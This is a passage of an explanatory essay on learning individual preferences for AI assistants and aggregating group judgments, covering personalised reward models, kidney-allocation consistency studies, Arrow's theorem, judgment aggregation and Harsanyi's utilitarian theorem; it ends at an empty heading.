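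Real answers are less reliable, especially near a tie. With a weight of 0.73 per euro, a user who values a point at €2 would accept the offer 68% of the time, and one who values it at €1 would accept 32% of the time. Doubling the offer to four points for six euros changes these figures to 81% and 19%, so the answer distinguishes the two users better. *Asking Smarter Questions* applies this idea by choosing the question whose answer has the most mutual information with the weights. Such a question divides the plausible weights into groups that each predict a different answer with some confidence.

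Larger differences between the items being compared help only up to a point. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, point out that people give ambiguous answers both when items are nearly identical and when they have nothing in common. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model accounts only for the first kind of ambiguity. Their method models both and uses that model to select questions.

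The best question also depends on what the assistant has to decide. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) aims to identify the best option instead of estimating every priority equally well, and to stop when further questions are no longer worth the user's effort. If only salad and pizza are left today, the assistant can ask which she wants. Her exact rate for health would help only with future menus.

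In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) needed the full set of weights. They asked participants to compare the results of whole allocation policies, such as deaths on the waiting list, survival after transplantation and equity, rather than choose between individual patients. Each answer rules out the weights that contradict it, with some allowance for error. Once the range has narrowed, the method switches to a slower procedure that provably converges on the participant's weights if the answers are reliable.

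Participants answered about 40 questions on average. They could also explain their answers in writing, and the researchers gave these explanations to language models to see whether this would predict choices better. None of the language-model methods was more accurate than the weighted sum. This supports using a weighted sum to compare transplant policies, where the objectives were few and explicit.

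### Placing a new user among shared features

Forty questions are reasonable for a decision about hearts, but few people would answer that many to set up a chatbot. A chatbot's replies also don't come with predefined features such as health and price. Personalised reward models address both problems by learning from other people which features of a reply matter, so a new user only has to supply her weights for those features.

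*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the need for individual reward models with a question on which 51% of users prefer one reply and 49% prefer another. A single reward model that always favours the majority's reply disappoints nearly half the users. The paper's model instead scores replies for each user with a weighted sum of features, as the additive model does for dishes.

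All users share the same features, but each has her own weights. A neural network learns the features from many people's comparisons, each labelled with who made it. The builder then freezes the features and fits a new user's weights to her own answers, as for the eight lunches. The comparisons used to learn the features must come from a varied group. Barreto and colleagues show that, for a fixed total number of comparisons, their bound on the error is lowest when each comparison comes from a different person.

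The model was tested on 500 simulated users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. After ten examples from a user, it predicted about 70% of that user's preferences correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which newer language models have since replaced, did no better than chance when given the same ten examples in their prompts.

*LoRe* (2025) and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) use the same structure. Shenfeld and colleagues also choose each user's questions one at a time, picking the pair of replies whose predicted difference in score could be furthest from the truth, given the weights that are still plausible. With ten answers from each user, their method produced replies that people preferred to GPT-4o's default replies 67% of the time. This result does not by itself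 show that the replies suited the individual, because some of the changes may have pleased almost everybody.

The fitted weights are hard to read as judgments of importance. Suppose the network learns two features, conciseness and formality, and a user gives each a weight of 1. The network could equally have learned their sum and difference, in which case the same user would have weights of 1 and 0 and every reply would get the same score. Ten answers also leave many weights plausible, and *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier methods for storing only one estimate per user.

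It is also uncertain how much personal weights add for real users. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, divided each user's weights into a part shared by the whole population and a personal part. They fitted this model to two collections of real people's comparisons, PRISM and Community Alignment. On Community Alignment, their model predicted 67% of the held-out choices, compared with 64% for a standard reward model. Setting all the personal parts to zero changed the accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so nearly all of the improvement came from the shared part. The result was the same for users who had made at least 250 comparisons. For 60 new users, fitting personal weights to five answers made predictions about 1.2 percentage points less accurate than using the shared weights alone.

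The method can detect personal preferences when they are strong enough. Among simulated users with opposing tastes, a user's own weights predicted her choices 40 percentage points better than another user's did. When the researchers added an artificial disagreement between two groups to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Real users may still differ in weaker ways, or in ways that a weighted sum of these features cannot express. All the experiments used features from one reward model, so features from another model might reveal differences that these did not.

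Eldagla and colleagues also found an error in the program that prepared LoRe's data. The program stored the preferred replies as ordinary text and the rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred reply by its punctuation. Correcting the format reduced LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the standard reward model's. LoRe's published figures are therefore not evidence that a few answers reveal a person's priorities.

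## Testing whether the model fits the person

The price of €1.50 per health point came from eight lunches, so its agreement with those lunches proves little. The builder needs evidence that was not used in the fitting. The model should predict new choices. The user should give much the same answers when the assistant repeats a question, rewords it or reorders the options. She should also recognise the model's reasons as her own.

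The main evidence on these tests comes from three kidney-allocation studies by a group of researchers based largely at Duke University. They asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants did not have to live with the results of their choices.

### Predicting unseen choices

The builder sets aside some of a person's answers, fits the model to the rest and counts how many of the withheld answers the model predicts correctly. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) withheld a fifth of each participant's choices.

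The resulting percentage means little by itself. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) trained a separate model for each of 52 participants, and on average the models of two different people chose the same patient in 73% of all possible pairs. Another person's model would therefore probably predict a participant's choices fairly well. An accuracy of 75% is not enough to show that a model fits a particular person. Reporting how much the model improves on another person's model, or on a single model for everyone, is more informative.

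In the eight-lunch example, an assistant that always predicts the dish the fitted weights favour is right six times out of eight. No other weights could do better, because the user did not choose the same way every time. Whether 75% is a poor result depends on how consistent she is, which the builder can learn only by repeating questions.

### Repeating the question

Boerstler and colleagues ran two studies, each with up to ten sessions over two weeks and 60 pairs of patients per session. They repeated six pairs in every session, shuffling the patients' positions and the order of their features to make the pairs harder to recognise. Nineteen people gave enough answers for analysis in the first study and 52 in the second. The second study described patients by years of life gained, elderly dependants, years on the waiting list, obesity and expected working hours.

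A participant's stability on a pair is the share of times she made her more frequent choice, so someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten is 80% stable. In the second study, average stability was at least 99% on the three easy pairs and between 86% and 88% on the three contested ones. In one contested pair, patient A had a dependant, had waited five years and would gain 10 years of life, while patient B had no dependants, had waited three years and would gain 20. Patient A received 53% of the answers, yet the average participant made her usual choice 86% of the time. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all the repeated pairs.

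Haste does not seem to explain the changes. On this contested pair, answers that departed from a participant's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the others. The number of differing features does not explain them well either, since one of the easy pairs differed on as many features as the contested ones. Answers were least stable when a participant's fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this even for someone whose priorities never change, because passing influences easily overturn a small lead.

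Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and checked how often two models chose the same patient. For comparison, they simulated participants who followed a fixed rule without making mistakes.

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Two different participants | 75% | 73% |
| Two sessions of the same participant | 81% | 80% |
| Two sessions of a simulated rule-follower | 88% | 89% |

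The rule-follower's sessions disagree on 11% or 12% of pairs only because 60 answers do not fully determine a model. More than half of the disagreement between a real participant's sessions could also come from having too few answers. The small gap between the first two rows also understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the models compared across participants used all of each participant's sessions, and models fitted to more data agree more.

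### The ceiling on accuracy

If a user chooses the salad over the pizza 86% of the time, no fixed prediction about that pair can be right more than 86% of the time. Averaging this figure over all the test questions gives a ceiling on the model's accuracy, set by how consistently the user chooses. An accuracy of 80% is good if the ceiling is 83% but poor if it is 98%.

A builder who can repeat each question only once has to calculate the ceiling indirectly. If the user makes her usual choice with probability s, and her two answers are independent, they agree with probability

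r = s² + (1 − s)².

If she makes her usual choice 86% of the time (s = 0.86), her two answers match about 76% of the time (r ≈ 0.76). Treating r as the ceiling on the model's accuracy would therefore set it ten points too low.

Stability scores from a few repetitions have the opposite fault. They run too high, because chance alone puts one option ahead. Someone who tossed a coin every time would average 66% stability over six answers and 59% over twenty. Stability also depends on the mix of questions. In the second study, average stability over the six repeated pairs was 93% and the participants' models averaged 89% accuracy, but the researchers had designed half of the repeated pairs to be easy. To get a ceiling that applies to the test, the builder should repeat a random sample of the test questions.

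Most chatbot training data do not allow this calculation. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), they typically contain a prompt, two replies and a label for the preferred one. More labels bring the estimate closer to a stable preference only if all the labels reflect the same one.

### Changed views and noise

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues followed a larger group to find out why answers change. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions, which were about two days apart on average. Each session had 60 pairs of patients described by eight features, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. On average, participants changed their answers to these repeated pairs between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

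The researchers split the participants at the median on two measures: how stable their answers were and how well the models of successive sessions agreed.

| Answers | Session models | People | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They did the same, from a more complex starting point |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Little; they kept using many features |
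| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | The importance of the features shifted between sessions |

The 55 people with unstable answers but stable models look like the close-call cases in the 2024 study. For the other groups, their choices have more than one possible explanation. People who came to rely on a single feature may have worked out what matters to them, or they may have been tired. The 153 people may have been revising their views or answering carelessly, and they did spend less time on each pair than the 55.

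Models trained on individual participants had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 than for the 147. The grouping explains part of this gap, since people whose sessions disagree are bound to be harder to predict. The trend over time is more informative. Keswani and colleagues trained a model on one session and tested it on the later ones. For three of the four possible training sessions, its error for the 153 grew with the number of questions since training. If these participants had fixed priorities and answered with a constant amount of noise, the error would have stayed level. Something therefore changed over time, possibly their priorities, though growing carelessness would have the same effect.

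The stability score ignores the order of the answers, so it cannot distinguish a change of mind from noise. The sequences AAAABBBB and ABABBABA both score 50%, but only AAAABBBB looks like a change of mind. A builder should look for switches that last, then ask the person why their answers changed. Keswani and colleagues conclude that records of choices, even over several sessions, do not show why an individual's preferences changed.

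### Changing the wording and the order

A person's preference about an outcome should stay the same when the outcome is described differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues tested this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) using PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. They picked three pairs of requests that they judged equivalent in meaning. In 71% of cases, the same person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, but in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different technical language.

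Wording may not account for all of that 17%. Nobody in PluriHarms rated exactly the same request twice, so the study can't show how often ratings change without any rewording. The kidney studies have a similar problem with order, because they shuffled patients and features at each repetition. Some of the instability they measured may come from participants favouring the patient on the left or the feature at the top.

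A builder can separate these effects by repeating some questions exactly, rewording others and reversing the order in a third set. If the user changes 14% of her answers when questions are repeated exactly and 25% when they are reworded, the wording accounts for about 11 percentage points. The builder should then show her several wordings of each question, so that the model does not learn the effect of a single wording.

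None of these tests can show that two people mean different things by a word such as "helpful", because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, each person can still be perfectly consistent in their own answers.

### Asking whether the reasons are hers

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States about how they would allocate kidneys. The interviewers asked each person to imagine sitting on a hospital committee and say which patient features should count. Each participant then decided between the two patients in each of three pairs and explained the decisions. Two of the pairs came from the 2024 study, where they had proved hard to answer consistently.

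The participants' explanations included several steps that a weighted sum leaves out. Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature, for example by considering whether a patient had dependants but not how many. Some ignored small differences, such as two years on the waiting list, and turned to the next feature. Others let one feature depend on another, counting only young dependants. When the decision was hard, some added up points, while others chose by a single prominent feature.

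A model that ignores such steps can be wrong in predictable ways. Suppose a participant thinks that having any dependants counts as much as five extra years of life, and that further dependants add nothing. Patient A has two dependants and would gain ten years, while patient B has one and would gain twelve, so she chooses B. A linear model fitted to her choices between patients with one dependant or none values each dependant at five years. It scores A at 2 × 5 + 10 = 20 and B at 5 + 12 = 17, so it predicts that she will choose A. Adding a yes-or-no feature for whether a patient has dependants would correct this, but more comparisons of the same kind would not.

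Repeated questions help the builder find such errors. If the model keeps mispredicting a pair that the person always answers the same way, its form is probably wrong. If the errors fall on pairs where her own answers vary, the model may already be as accurate as her consistency allows. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) uses the 2024 kidney data to develop models with individual rules and transformations, such as a logarithm that makes each additional year of life count for less than the one before.

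A model's reasons are harder to check than its predictions. Many interviewees chose weighting as the best description of their method but could give only relative weights, not exact numbers. The lunch assistant could therefore ask its user whether she would pay €1.50 for one more health point, or show her a choice where the model's reason and a rival reason lead to different dishes. It should not ask her whether 0.6 is the right weight for health.

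Her answer is also evidence, but it can be wrong. In the five-session study, participants who completed every session rated how much each feature had influenced them. Those with the most stable answers gave ratings that differed more from the importance estimated from their choices than other people's did. They used few features but reported that many mattered. They may have overstated the minor features, or those features may have mattered only in near-ties, which were rare among the random pairs. We should be most confident in a reason when the person endorses it and a model built on it predicts her choices.

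### Constructing preferences while answering

Four of the 20 interviewees changed their opinion about a feature while explaining it. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two of them reconsidered whether dependants should count. The psychologist Paul Slovic's 1995 theory of constructed preferences explains such changes. In this theory, people often have no complete ranking in memory and build an answer from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time.

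Ghafouri and colleagues review the evidence for this theory. People may choose A over B but give B the higher rating when they score each option separately. They also respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, even though the two are equivalent. The political scientist John Zaller proposed that a person holds many considerations on a political issue and answers from the ones that come to mind. Similarly, a participant deciding who should get a kidney may choose the patient with children if she has just thought about a child losing a parent. On another day, she may think first of the years a younger patient would gain and choose that patient instead.

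On a strong reading of the theory, there is nothing stable to model, and a fitted weight describes only the questionnaire. Some answers fit this reading. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, for several political questions, people's answers were only weakly related to those they had given months earlier. In PRISM, a collection of chatbot ratings used to test personal weights, one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

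The kidney studies count against the strong reading as a general claim, though the 99% stability on easy pairs is weaker evidence than it looks. Nearly everyone gave the same answers to those pairs, so they reveal little about any one person's priorities. The contested pairs are better evidence, because participants disagreed with one another about them. Stability on these pairs still averaged 86% to 88%, far above the 59% that coin-tossing would produce over twenty answers. Most participants therefore drew on concerns that lasted, at least over two weeks. They could have constructed their answers afresh each time and still reached the same ones from those concerns.

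Individuals varied from 50% to 100% on the contested pairs, so the strong reading may be true of some people on some questions. Others may not have settled their views yet. An interviewee who changes her mind after thinking of a new reason has arguably improved her judgment, and a model of her earlier answer would be out of date. None of the three studies tested whether answers became more stable after this kind of reflection.

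### What the builder can do

The builder can let people say that they are undecided. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave two groups 15 choices between two patients who needed a kidney, and let only one group answer "flip a coin". In the group that had to choose a patient, 83% of votes went to the more popular one. In the other group, that patient received 89% of the votes if coin flips are ignored, and 77% if each flip counts as half a vote for each patient. Neither way of counting reproduced the result of the forced choices.

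One of their models adds a score λ for indecision. If the salad leads the pizza by d, the chances of salad, pizza and "undecided" are proportional to e^d, e^(−d) and e^λ. With λ = 1, the user is undecided 57% of the time when the lead is 0.2 and 27% of the time when it is 2. In a second experiment, this model predicted the withheld answers of 29 out of 106 people better than any alternative, while the standard model, which does not treat indecision separately, did best for only five. For another 22, the best model was one in which people hesitate when both patients seem deserving. An undecided answer therefore does not always mean a tie. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that language models facing such cases tend to commit to one patient. They are therefore a poor substitute for asking people.

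The assistant can give more weight to reflective answers. It could show the user the main considerations on each side, ask again a few days later and double the weight of an answer she confirms, which has the same effect in the logistic loss as recording the choice twice. Response time is a poor measure of reflection because people take longer over close calls. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, answers that took at least nine seconds were 92% stable, compared with 93% for all answers. Giving more weight to recent answers makes sense if the user has changed her view, but not if she was tired in the last session.

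When a person's answers to a question do not settle, the builder can have the model make no prediction for that question. This is better than excluding inconsistent people altogether. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The link between inconsistency and lower ratings may come partly from the scale, because someone who rates everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But excluding inconsistent people would still remove many of the more permissive opinions.

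When the assistant has no prediction, its response depends on the stakes. It can ask its user whether she wants the salad or the pizza today. If the decision is which of two patients gets a kidney, the system could show the doctors both patients and the considerations that the person's answers kept switching between, without recommending either patient.

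## Deciding what a group's judgment should mean

If an assistant orders for one user, its builder can check the model against her answers, but a whole office has no single person whose answers can serve as that check, so the builder must first decide what "the group's judgment" means.

### Four meanings of a collective judgment

Suppose five colleagues, one of whom uses a wheelchair, can spend a small surplus on cheaper lunches or on a ramp to the canteen. Four choose cheaper lunches when the assistant asks what each of them wants for herself, but four choose the ramp when it asks what would be best for all five.

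The economist John Harsanyi (1955) distinguished these two kinds of answer in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, calling them subjective and ethical preferences. Later writers call them personal and moral preferences. According to Heath (1988), Harsanyi wanted judgments of social welfare to rest on moral preferences. A survey that only asks "which do you prefer?" collects a mixture, because some people answer for themselves and others for everyone. Adding these answers together also counts Dana's interest twice, once in her own answer and again in the answers of colleagues who were thinking of her.

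A collective judgment can also be a position that the group defends as its own. If the office promised last year that everyone would be able to reach the canteen, it cannot choose cheaper lunches without accounting for that promise. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give the example of a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September it has to decide whether to reduce other spending, and its earlier votes are relevant to that decision.

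Finally, a collective judgment can be an agreement that all the members accept. The five might agree to build the ramp this year and spend next year's surplus on lunches. This plan may be nobody's favourite, and whether they accept it depends partly on what happens if they fail to agree.

### Majority cycles

The obvious way to summarize what people think is to take a majority vote on each pair of options. Suppose three colleagues rank the values that should guide the office's orders.

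| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Health | Cost | Speed |
| Ben | Cost | Speed | Health |
| Cleo | Speed | Health | Cost |

Ann and Cleo put health above cost, Ann and Ben put cost above speed, and Ben and Cleo put speed above health. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that this can happen.

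Voting in rounds hides the problem without solving it, because whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the winner. If health faces cost first, health wins and then loses to speed. Similarly, health wins overall if cost faces speed first, and cost wins overall if speed faces health first. Of the 216 ways in which three people can rank three values without ties, 12 produce a cycle. Better data about Ann, Ben and Cleo would not help, because the assistant already has their rankings right.

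### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other procedure could do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions for a procedure that turns individual rankings into a group ranking:

- Unrestricted domain: it works for every combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: it always produces a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties.
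- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers A to B, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the group always adopts.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how the members rank A and B.

Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. We can prove this by assuming the four conditions other than non-dictatorship and showing that they produce a dictator. A set of members can force health above cost if the group ranks health above cost whenever they all do and everyone else ranks cost above health. By weak Pareto, all the members together can force any order.

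If some members of a group can force it to rank one option above another, they can do the same for any pair of options. Suppose Ann and Ben can force health above cost. Suppose also that both rank health first, cost second and speed third, while Cleo puts cost first and ranks the other two in either order. The group puts health above cost because Ann and Ben force it, and cost above speed because everyone agrees, so by transitivity it puts health above speed. By independence, this result depends only on how people rank health and speed, and it holds whichever of the two Cleo prefers. Ann and Ben can therefore force health above speed, and similar steps cover the remaining pairs.

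The next step uses the three colleagues' rankings in the table. Ann and Ben both put cost above speed, so the group does too. If the group also puts health above speed, Ann has forced this alone, since Ben and Cleo disagree with her. If not, the group ranks speed at least as high as health, so it must put cost above health. Ben has then forced that alone, since Ann and Cleo disagree with him. Either way, one person can force one order and hence every order, which makes that person a dictator. In a larger group, the same argument applies to sets of people and shrinks them step by step to a single member.

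Each way out of the theorem has a price.

| Way out | What it gives up | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that everyone judges the options along one common line | Unrestricted domain | It fails when people disagree along several lines |
| Let the group's indifference be intransitive | Part of social ordering | Some set of people gets its way when united, and each of them has a veto |
| Fix the ranking in advance | Weak Pareto | It can overrule a unanimous group |
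| Follow one person | Non-dictatorship | The others matter only where she is indifferent |
| Use whole rankings, as the Borda rule and distance-based consensus do | Independence | A third option can decide between two others |
| Collect grades or comparable utilities | Arrow's restriction to rankings | People must use the grades or units in the same way |

Placing options on a common line works well for some questions. In the encyclopedia's example, three bears share a pot of porridge. Papa likes it as hot as possible, Mama as cold as possible, and Baby prefers warm, then hot, then cold. Each bear likes the porridge less the further it is from their favourite temperature, and majority voting gives the order warm, hot, cold. The economist Duncan Black showed that with an odd number of such voters, majority voting never produces a cycle and the middle voter's favourite wins. A spending limit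 for lunch could work like this. But health, cost and speed have no natural order along a line, so a builder cannot expect rankings of values to fit the pattern.

Grades avoid the impossibility because they carry more information than rankings. If everyone grades each value as "vital", "useful" or "minor", the assistant can rank the values by their median grades, and this rule satisfies all five conditions, restated for grades. But if Ann calls almost everything vital and Ben calls almost nothing vital, their grades may give the assistant no more information than their rankings would, in which case an impossibility result similar to Arrow's applies.

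Independence has the weakest defence of the five. The political scientist Gerry Mackie points out that it excludes relevant options as well as irrelevant ones. In the American presidential election of 2000, it would make the group's ranking of Gore and Bush independent of what voters thought of Nader, who was on the ballot. Abandoning it creates practical problems, though, because a voter can then help her favourite by insincerely ranking its main rival last, and a new dish can change the order of two old ones, as happened with the second salad counter.

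### Votes on reasons and votes on conclusions

Majority voting can also fail on yes-or-no questions if the answers depend on one another. List and Pettit use an example from the legal literature, in which three judges decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is legally liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
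|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge reasons correctly, but a majority accepts each premise while a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The defendant wins if the court votes only on the conclusion, but loses if it votes on each premise and draws the conclusion from the results.

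Another of their examples shows an even wider gap. Three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable. Each employee denies a different one of these claims, so every claim gets two votes out of three. Voting on the claims therefore commits the group to a sacrifice that all three employees reject.

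List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure that meets some modest conditions always turns the members' consistent judgments into a consistent set for the group. A group can follow the majority on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can stay consistent and overrule the majority on at least one question. The court could overrule the majority on the conclusion, or it could keep its verdict of "not liable" and withdraw a premise.

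The choice depends partly on the purpose of the judgment. A court or a promotions committee owes people its reasons, which favours voting on the premises. Three employees deciding whether to give up their own money have good grounds to vote on that directly. The builder of a shared assistant faces the same choice, because the office could vote separately on which values matter and on which dishes serve them, or vote only on the dishes.

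### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi used richer information than Arrow by starting from preferences between lotteries. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out his theorem for a fixed population with three assumptions:

- The ranking of lotteries by how good they are for each person satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
- The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall satisfies them too.
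- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

We can therefore represent the overall ranking as a weighted sum of individual von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ, in which every weight is positive.

A small example shows why overall utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Ann and Ben have to share one dish. The salad has a utility of 1 for Ann and 0 for Ben, the pizza has 0 for Ann and 1 for Ben, and a wrap has 0.5 for both. Tossing a coin between salad and pizza also gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, so the toss and the wrap are equally good for each. By the third assumption, they are therefore equally good overall. By the second, the overall utility of the toss is halfway between those of the salad and the pizza, so the wrap's is too.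 The same reasoning applies to every other mixture, and only a weighted sum, perhaps with a constant added, always preserves these averages.

The wrap leaves Ann and Ben equally well off, whereas the toss is certain to leave one of them with nothing. Someone who values equality in itself will rank the wrap higher, and must therefore reject one of the assumptions. Greaves notes that some philosophers reject the third for this reason, while others doubt that an impartial ranking has to satisfy the axioms of expected utility. Another objection to the third assumption is that, when the builder takes each person's ranking from their preferences, it defers to their factual beliefs as well as their tastes. For example, Ann and Ben may both favour a gamble only because they are wrong about the odds.

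The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, that Harsanyi's theorem does not support utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being) because von Neumann–Morgenstern utility need not measure well-being. *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark, 2005) traces the objection to the claim that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory is ordinal, whereas Harsanyi's conclusion needs cardinal utility. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of her well-being. If Ann has a well-being of 16 and Ben has 0, their utilities sum to 4 + 0 = 4. If each has a well-being of 4, their utilities sum to 2 + 2 = 4. Adding utilities therefore ranks the two outcomes equally, although total well-being is 16 in the first and 8 in the second.

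Some replies add to the mathematics. Mongin (1994) proves a version of the theorem that covers many possible sets of utility functions, and Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) strengthen the assumptions so that the conclusion has a utilitarian meaning. Greaves considers these additions unnecessary. She argues that "well-being" was indefinite before decision theory, just as "twice as big" is ambiguous for a cube because it could refer to side length or volume. On her view, Harsanyi was therefore free to choose a scale, and the dispute is about words.

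If her reply is correct, Harsanyi can rightly be called a utilitarian, but the utilities being added are still the same. They come from choices between gambles, so a builder who adds them up lets people's caution about risk determine how much one person's loss counts against another's gain.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. A builder could set them all to 1, but that is meaningful only if Ann's units are comparable with Ben's. The next table gives three people's utilities for a shared dish, where 0 is the utility of failing to agree and having no lunch. It also compares the sum of the utilities with two other rules. The product comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining, and the minimum, which is the utility of the worst-off person, comes from the philosopher John Rawls.

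| | Ann | Ben | Cleo | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 10 | 9 | 1 | **20** | 90 | 1 |
| Pizza | 8 | 6 | 3 | 17 | **144** | 3 |
| Soup | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 | 80 | **4** |

Maximising the sum selects the salad, which Cleo can barely eat. Maximising the minimum selects the soup, though Ann loses a lot. Maximising the product selects the pizza, because the product depends on proportional changes. Raising Cleo from 1 to 3 triples it, which outweighs the losses of the other two. All three rules belong to one family that maximises the sum of u^(1−α)/(1−α), where α measures aversion to inequality. At α = 0 this is the plain sum. At α = 1 it becomes the sum of logarithms, which ranks options as the product does, and as α grows indefinitely it approaches the minimum.

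If we multiply all of Cleo's utilities by 4, her preferences stay the same, even between lotteries, because a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale has no fixed unit. But the sums become 23 for the salad, 26 for the pizza and 25 for the soup, so the pizza wins. Multiplying by 10 instead gives 29, 44 and 49, so the soup wins. Any of the three dishes can have the highest total, depending on a factor that we cannot learn from Cleo's choices.

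This change doesn't affect the product's ranking, because it multiplies every dish's score by the same number. But the product's ranking does depend on the zero point. If we add 5 to each of Cleo's utilities, the products are 540, 384 and 180, and the salad wins. Adding 5 doesn't affect the sum's ranking, since every total rises by 5. Either change can affect the minimum's ranking, because it depends on whether Cleo is worse off than Ann.

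The sum and the minimum therefore require comparing utilities between people. The product does not, as long as each person's zero is fixed, here at having no lunch. Arrow thought that adding different people's utilities made no sense, so he admitted only rankings. Sen later showed that cardinal utilities with an arbitrary zero and unit do not avoid Arrow's impossibility result unless they are comparable between people. Harsanyi held that the weights could have an objective basis if one knew enough about the people, and would otherwise depend on value judgments.

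A common shortcut is to score each person's worst option 0 and their best option 1. This is easy to compute, but it involves a judgment that the difference between worst and best matters equally for everyone. A colleague who would end up in hospital after eating the peanut noodles then has no more influence than one who finds them dull.

### Which compromises people prefer

If a group's judgment is supposed to be an acceptable agreement, it matters what people regard as a good compromise. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked American adults to choose among three proposals from an imaginary health department. Each proposal would benefit three groups of equal size, for example by shortening their waiting times or lowering the cost of a visit. One proposal might save the first group $1 per visit and the other two $101 each, while another might save every group $51.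 Adding the three groups' savings ranks the unequal proposal higher, by 203 to 153, but multiplying them ranks the equal one higher, by 132,651 to 10,201.

The researchers ran four versions with 102 participants each. One version showed only numbers. The other three added a bar chart whose areas correspond to the sum, a three-dimensional chart whose volumes correspond to the product, or both.

| Aid | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal | Chose the shared favourite when the rules agreed |
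|---|---|---|---|
| Area chart | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume chart | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% | 76% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 42% |

Random choice would give 33% in every cell. The preference for the product was strong even with the area chart, which should have shifted choices toward the sum. The version without charts is weaker evidence, because the 42% result on cases where both rules agreed suggests that many participants struggled with the numbers.

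In the $51 example, maximising the minimum or simply preferring equal shares would lead to the same choice as maximising the product. Moore and colleagues therefore tested cases where these rules lead to different choices, and participants again chose the option with the highest product. This was true whether the competing rule was the minimum or a sum with a penalty for inequality, whatever the size of the penalty.

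The wording may have contributed to the result, because participants were asked to choose the "best compromise", which suggests something for everyone. They might have answered differently if asked which proposal would do the most good. They also had no stake in the outcome. The product's ranking of the proposals also depends on the zero point. If each group were already saving $100 and the calculation included it, the product would favour the unequal proposal, by about 4.1 million to 3.4 million. The experiments therefore support the product only when benefits are measured from the present situation, as they were in the proposals.

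The choice of rule matters in a minority of cases. When the researchers drew the benefits at random between 1 and 101, the sum and the product gave different results 17% of the time. In Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset that lists the values for and against everyday actions, they gave different results in 1,521 of 98,694 cases. The researchers also gave the scenarios to GPT-4, whose answers favoured the product even more strongly than people's did. But in the main set of scenarios, when both rules favoured the same proposal, GPT-4 chose it more often than chance only if its instructions described how to calculate the product.

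### Whose judgments count

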